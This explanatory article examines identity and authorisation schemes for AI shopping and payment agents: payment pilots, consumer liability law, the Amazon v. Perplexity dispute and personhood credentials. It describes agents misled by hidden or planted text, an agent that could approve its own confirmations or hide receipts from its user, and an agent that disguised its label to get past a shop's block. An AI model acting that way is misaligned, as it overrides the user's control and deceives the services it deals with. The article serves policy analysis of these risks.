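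The researchers say that a stated budget removes the needless prompts and keeps the protection, but it is hard to see how it could do both. If a $300 budget counts as permission to spend $300, an agent tricked into buying a $295 racket also has permission. Confirmation also fails if users approve everything they see, a problem South and colleagues had warned about in 2025 for permission requests.

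In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) suggest keeping evidence of good conduct in a separate record. Hsu is a former acting head of the agency that supervises American national banks. The working draft, published in September, places "know-your-agent" in a layer that establishes who is acting and on whose authority. A reliability profile would contain a testable claim about how independently one deployed agent works, in what setting, which actions it may take and what controls contain it. The agent's credential could point to the profile, so a payment company could look up both.

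Each profile would state how good its evidence is. At the lowest level, a bank compiles its own documents and tests nothing. At the next, the bank tests the agent, including with instructions hidden in outside material. At the highest, an independent assessor runs the tests. A change to the model or its tools could void the profile, whereas an identity credential can stay valid while the agent behind it changes. Under the draft, if the logs show that staff approve everything by reflex, the profile must class the agent as more independent than the bank's policy states.

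This is the right kind of evidence for the question signatures leave open, but it is still a proposal. Hsu and colleagues haven't settled who would qualify as an independent assessor, and they acknowledge that banks have an incentive to classify their own agents favourably. They also wrote the proposal for financial institutions. A bank might pay to test an agent that handles its payments, but it is less clear who would pay to test an agent that buys tennis rackets.

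### Who pays for an unwanted purchase

Mastercard leaves dispute resolution outside the specification. Fourez says the record will help the parties settle disputes "quickly and fairly", but the record only supplies evidence. Existing law and card rules decide who bears the loss, and the user usually bears it when a purchase was unwanted but within the mandate.

In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z limit a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder got no benefit from it. The buyer who signed a $300 spending limit for Tennis Warehouse gave actual authority for a $295 racket, so she would have to pay for it even if she dislikes it.

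Debit cards come under Regulation E, which can be harsher on consumers. Under the official commentary, a consumer who gives someone her card and permission to use it is fully liable if that person exceeds the permission, until she tells the bank to stop accepting the person's transfers. If a court treated an agent the same way, the traveller could owe the whole $520 despite her $400 limit. Regulators wrote these rules with people who borrow cards in mind, and it is uncertain how they apply to software.

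The card networks' rules let a bank reverse a payment for reasons such as fraud, non-delivery or goods that don't match their description, but not because the customer regrets the purchase. In an online sale, the shop usually bears the cost of a successful fraud claim unless the cardholder went through an extra identity check. A signed mandate therefore helps the shop most when a customer says she never approved a purchase that her limits allowed. It helps the customer when the purchase broke her limits, but Mastercard's specification doesn't settle who pays if a shop or network failed to enforce them.

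She may have a better claim if the shop gave her agent a false product description. She could argue that the shop misrepresented the goods, or dispute the payment with her bank because they were not as described. She would first have to discover that the description was false. The mandate records the basket and the price but not the text the agent relied on, and the shop may have changed the page by then. If a stranger planted the false text in a customer review, the shop may have done nothing wrong, and she would have to seek compensation from the agent's operator, whose terms may exclude such losses.

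Her most useful protection may be the right to return a purchase. Consumers in the European Union have 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases of goods, for any reason, so a buyer there could return the racket. That right does not cover flights, and American law has no general equivalent for online shopping. For flights booked at least a week before departure, American rules require airlines either to hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or to allow free cancellation within 24 hours. If the traveller's agent booked the wrong flight for $390 directly with an airline that allows cancellation, she would have a day to notice and cancel. After that, any refund would depend on the fare's terms.

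## Later 2026: trials, undeclared agents and privacy

The 2026 trials began with payments between businesses that already deal with each other, which are safer than a consumer's flight booking. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes two of these trials.

Visa ran a pilot with BILL, whose software pays companies' bills, and Billtrust, whose software collects money for suppliers. After the buyer approves an invoice, an agent starts the payment. Billtrust checks the agent under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, and BILL then completes the payment. The pilot is live, so it shows that a supplier's platform can recognise an agent working for a buyer on another platform. It hardly tests the agent's judgement, because the invoice already fixes the supplier and the amount. If somebody approved a forged invoice, the payment would still go through.

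Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain payments unit, and the South Korean card company Hyundai Card gave an agent more to decide. The agent managed the euros in Hyundai Card's Frankfurt account and could ask to exchange currency when the account needed it. Hyundai Card set the limits in a signed mandate. Kinexys verified the agent's identity and authority and checked each request against the mandate. Kinexys's own AI agent could then execute the trade, refer it to a person or refuse it. Referral improves on a plain spending limit because a treasurer may want to see an unusual trade even when the mandate allows it. But Daly doesn't report whether fixed rules or a model chose between the three outcomes. If a model chose, an attacker might be able to mislead it too.

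The Kinexys trial was a proof of concept with one agent on each side, and dealings with many agents are left for later phases. J.P. Morgan also knew whose account it was, so it didn't need a credential to know whom to hold responsible. Neither trial covered a stranger's agent arriving at a shop, where KYA has the most to offer. Daly gives no figures for refused requests or attempted fraud.

In July, Visa and the payment company LianLian let an agent make more of the purchasing decisions. According to Grant (2026), it worked out what the buyer needed, suggested and compared suppliers, placed the order and paid within set limits. Grant describes only one transaction, and Daly considers the independent selection of suppliers still far off. Visa's earlier pilots included consumer purchases, and FinTech Global's *Visa pilots prove secure AI-driven payments are ready for mainstream use* puts their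 total at "hundreds" of controlled transactions. Those are enough to show that the parts work together, but too few to support the headline. Fraud affects far fewer than one in a hundred ordinary card payments, so a few hundred payments might well include no fraud even without any credentials.

### How much agents buy

The best available figure for actual spending comes from x402, a payment protocol developed by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. When an agent requests data or computing through an ordinary web request, the server replies with a price and delivers once the agent pays, usually in a digital token tied to the dollar. Bloomberg, using data from x402's own website, had reported a volume of $24 million. In April 2026 a16z crypto estimated about $1.6 million a month after removing artificial activity such as wash trading, in which traders deal with themselves to inflate the numbers.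 The firm doesn't explain in the article how it filtered out this activity, but it would gain from a larger number because of its investments, which makes its low estimate easier to believe.

This total leaves out agents' card payments and mostly covers a different sort of trade, in which agents use such systems to buy services such as web scraping and image generation, often for tiny sums. A marketplace run by the payment companies Stripe and Tempo handled more than 34,000 transactions in its first week. Its fees started at $0.003, and if every transaction had been at that price, the week's trade would have come to about $100.

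Visa had cited a much more dramatic figure in 2025, the 4,700% rise in AI-driven traffic to American shops. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for senior leaders from the consultancy Public Digital, explains that this figure counted visits that began with a link from an AI service, and that the rise started from a tiny base. Most of these visitors were researching a purchase, and they were less likely to buy than other visitors. A shopper who reads a chatbot's advice and then clicks through to the shop herself needs no agent credential. The figure is therefore very weak evidence that people let AI pay for products, although it is evidence that they use AI to choose them.

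### Agents that look like their users

Registries and signatures help only with agents that use them. An undeclared agent carries no credential and looks like its human user to a website. Loosemore explains that this may be common because only some agents run in a browser on a company's cloud servers, where they can sign their requests. Others work in the user's own browser, inside apps on the user's phone or through the phone's operating system. If the traveller logs in to the airline's site and hands over to such an agent, the airline may receive the same cookies, account details and device signals as it would from her. Bot filters may flag the clicks as probably automated, but they can't establish whether she asked the agent to buy anything.

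He concludes that a valid login proves control of the account, but not that a person pressed the button. Services should check credentials where agents offer them, but they should also cap spending, ask for fresh confirmation before anything unusual or irreversible, send a receipt and provide a way to undo the result. An airline could ask every customer to approve fares above $500 and let them cancel within a day. That would catch the traveller's $520 ticket even if the airline didn't know an agent was involved. A wrong ticket at $450 wouldn't need approval, but the receipt would alert her in time to cancel.

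Confirmation works only if the agent can't supply it. Software that controls her browser can click "yes" itself, so the question has to reach her by another route, such as a fingerprint check on her phone. An agent with access to her email might also file the receipt before she reads it. Because the airline can't tell whether a person or an agent is clicking, its human customers have to answer the same questions. A service can limit this burden by reserving the checks for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse.

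Loosemore's checklist for agents includes the rule "No signature, no entry". A service can apply that rule only to visitors it recognises as software. If services refuse declared agents and disguised ones get through, operators have a reason to disguise their agents.

Measuring how many agents identify themselves is hard for much the same reason. A website can count signed requests, but an agent that passes for a customer is counted as a human visitor. The companies that make agents could supply the missing number, because they know how many sessions they run and how many they sign. Some undeclared agents are still caught, and Amazon's attempts to keep them out have led to the most important court case on the subject so far.

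### Amazon and Perplexity

In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. Amazon had already told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use Amazon's store. The Assistant used it anyway, and Perplexity chose not to identify the agent in the "user-agent string", a label sent with each web request. Amazon was at first able to identify and block the Assistant. The two companies disagree about whether Perplexity then knowingly changed the label to get back in.

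Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes Amazon's argument that Perplexity was trespassing with "code rather than a lockpick". Amazon also said that the agent might miss the best price or delivery option and could create security risks. Perplexity called the legal threats bullying. It said that a user's agent "works for you, not for Perplexity", as Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported, and that companies have no right to discriminate between customers based on the AI they choose.

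In March 2026 a district judge indicated that the case was a close call but ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon's store. The Ninth Circuit federal appeals court suspended the order and then cancelled it on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote for the panel in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers, as the federal hacking law requires. On the facts before the court, only the user's browser communicates with Amazon's servers. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity and receives instructions about where to go next. The user therefore accesses Amazon, with the Assistant as a tool. Amazon's claim under California's equivalent law failed for the same reason.

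Smith added that the hacking law is mainly a criminal statute, so courts resolve genuine ambiguity against liability. Amazon's reading might have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity get in. He also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Its expert's only example of a security risk on a shopping site came from a site other than Amazon.

The dispute centered on the missing label, but the court did not decide whether an agent must identify itself. Smith limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" on this record. He left open other kinds of claim and the possibility that Perplexity controls the Assistant closely enough to be the one gaining access. Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

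The reasoning depends on Perplexity's servers never contacting Amazon's, which would not be true of an agent that runs in a company's cloud browser. Cloud agents are among the easiest to sign and recognise, but a developer worried about hacking law might now prefer to run the agent in the user's own browser, where shops have most trouble detecting it.

Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court. Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If Amazon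 proves this, it may be able to reopen the question of access, because Smith based his answer so closely on the facts he had.

Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, the evening before. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can't see passwords. An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps and said the agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions" about whether to take part.

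That statement combines two demands. The first is reasonable, since a shop that can't recognise an agent will struggle to investigate when something goes wrong. The second would let Amazon turn away an agent because it had identified itself, and Perplexity knew that Amazon would refuse. A KYA credential would have made the refusal easier to enforce. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, so it also has a commercial reason to keep rivals out, which strengthens critics' gatekeeping objection to registries. Agents would have more reason to declare themselves if shops had to admit them on fair terms, but the ruling doesn't require this.

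### Anonymity and personhood credentials

Requiring an agent to declare itself reveals less than requiring it to name the person behind it. If every agent had to name that person, people could no longer use one anonymously to look for a divorce lawyer or compare treatments for an illness. Records of agent use could also reveal more than a browsing history, because people give agents whole tasks, including their reasons and limits. A log of those tasks would show what someone was trying to do as well as which pages they opened.

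Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) warn in *Personhood credentials* that institutions overwhelmed by AI-driven deception might link each person's legal identity to "a complete record of their digital activity". They propose a credential that proves its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. It is meant to counter fake accounts, bot networks and agents that misrepresent whose goals they serve.

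Under the scheme, an issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential, and nobody can trace how she uses it. A government might, for example, offer one to everybody with a tax number. The traveller would keep hers on her phone. When her agent reached a website, the phone would produce a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation which shows that she holds a valid credential without showing which one. The site would know her only by a pseudonym that works nowhere else. If her agent made hundreds of false bookings, the site could ban the pseudonym, and she couldn't use the same credential to get another. Two sites couldn't match their pseudonyms for her even if they and the issuer pooled their records.

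KYAPay's default identifiers also differ from shop to shop, but its issuer knows who the customer is. Personhood credentials protect her privacy from the issuer as well. They make it harder to run a thousand fake customers, though somebody could still rent credentials from willing people. Adler and colleagues also want several issuers, to avoid concentrating power in one, so a person might obtain more than one credential.

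This is a good answer to the privacy objection for browsing, comparing prices and posting on forums. It works less well for the disputed $520 fare. The airline could ban the traveller's pseudonym but could not use it to find her and recover money. She would probably have given her name for the ticket anyway. Sites could sensibly accept anonymous proof for most visits and ask for a name only when the transaction needs one. Chan and colleagues proposed a middle option, in which an intermediary holds the name. The shop never sees it, but the user has to trust the intermediary.

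Some of this now exists. In October 2025 Cloudflare proposed anonymous credentials that would let a site limit how often a user's agents make requests without learning who the user is. In March 2026 World, an identity project that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, released AgentKit. It lets people whom World has verified give an agent proof of that verification, including an agent that pays through x402. World verifies people by scanning their irises, and in 2024 privacy regulators in Spain and Hong Kong ordered it to stop collecting the scans. An agent can therefore withhold its user's name from a shop, but the user may first have to give another company more sensitive data, such as an iris scan.

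### Recommendations and duties

Public bodies have so far mostly offered advice. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identifying and authorising AI agents. NIST asked for comments on a possible project to apply existing identity standards, such as OAuth, to agents that organisations use. It also asked about recording what agents do and limiting prompt injection. NIST cannot make a shop or developer follow its guidance, but companies often adopt its standards and customers may write them into contracts.

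More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including researchers, companies and government institutes, reached a similar position after a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026. They backed research priorities that included ways to identify and authenticate agents so that others can trace the agents' actions. A companion document lists "traceable identity" among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The breadth of the group suggests that the aim is widely shared, but the research priorities and good practice it set out are not legally binding.

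Binding rules exist in related areas. KYC rules still apply to a bank account that an agent operates. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This would cover an agent that telephones a hotel receptionist, but it doesn't clearly cover one that fills in the hotel's booking form. It also doesn't require either agent to reveal who it is acting for.

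European payment law comes closer to Loosemore's limits on actions. Since 2019 it has generally required banks and other payment firms to confirm an online payment with two independent proofs, such as a fingerprint and possession of a phone, and to tie the confirmation to the exact amount and payee. The rules exempt some payments, including many below €30. Unless an exemption applies, the payment firm has to confirm a $520 fare in this way whether the traveller or her agent filled in the form.
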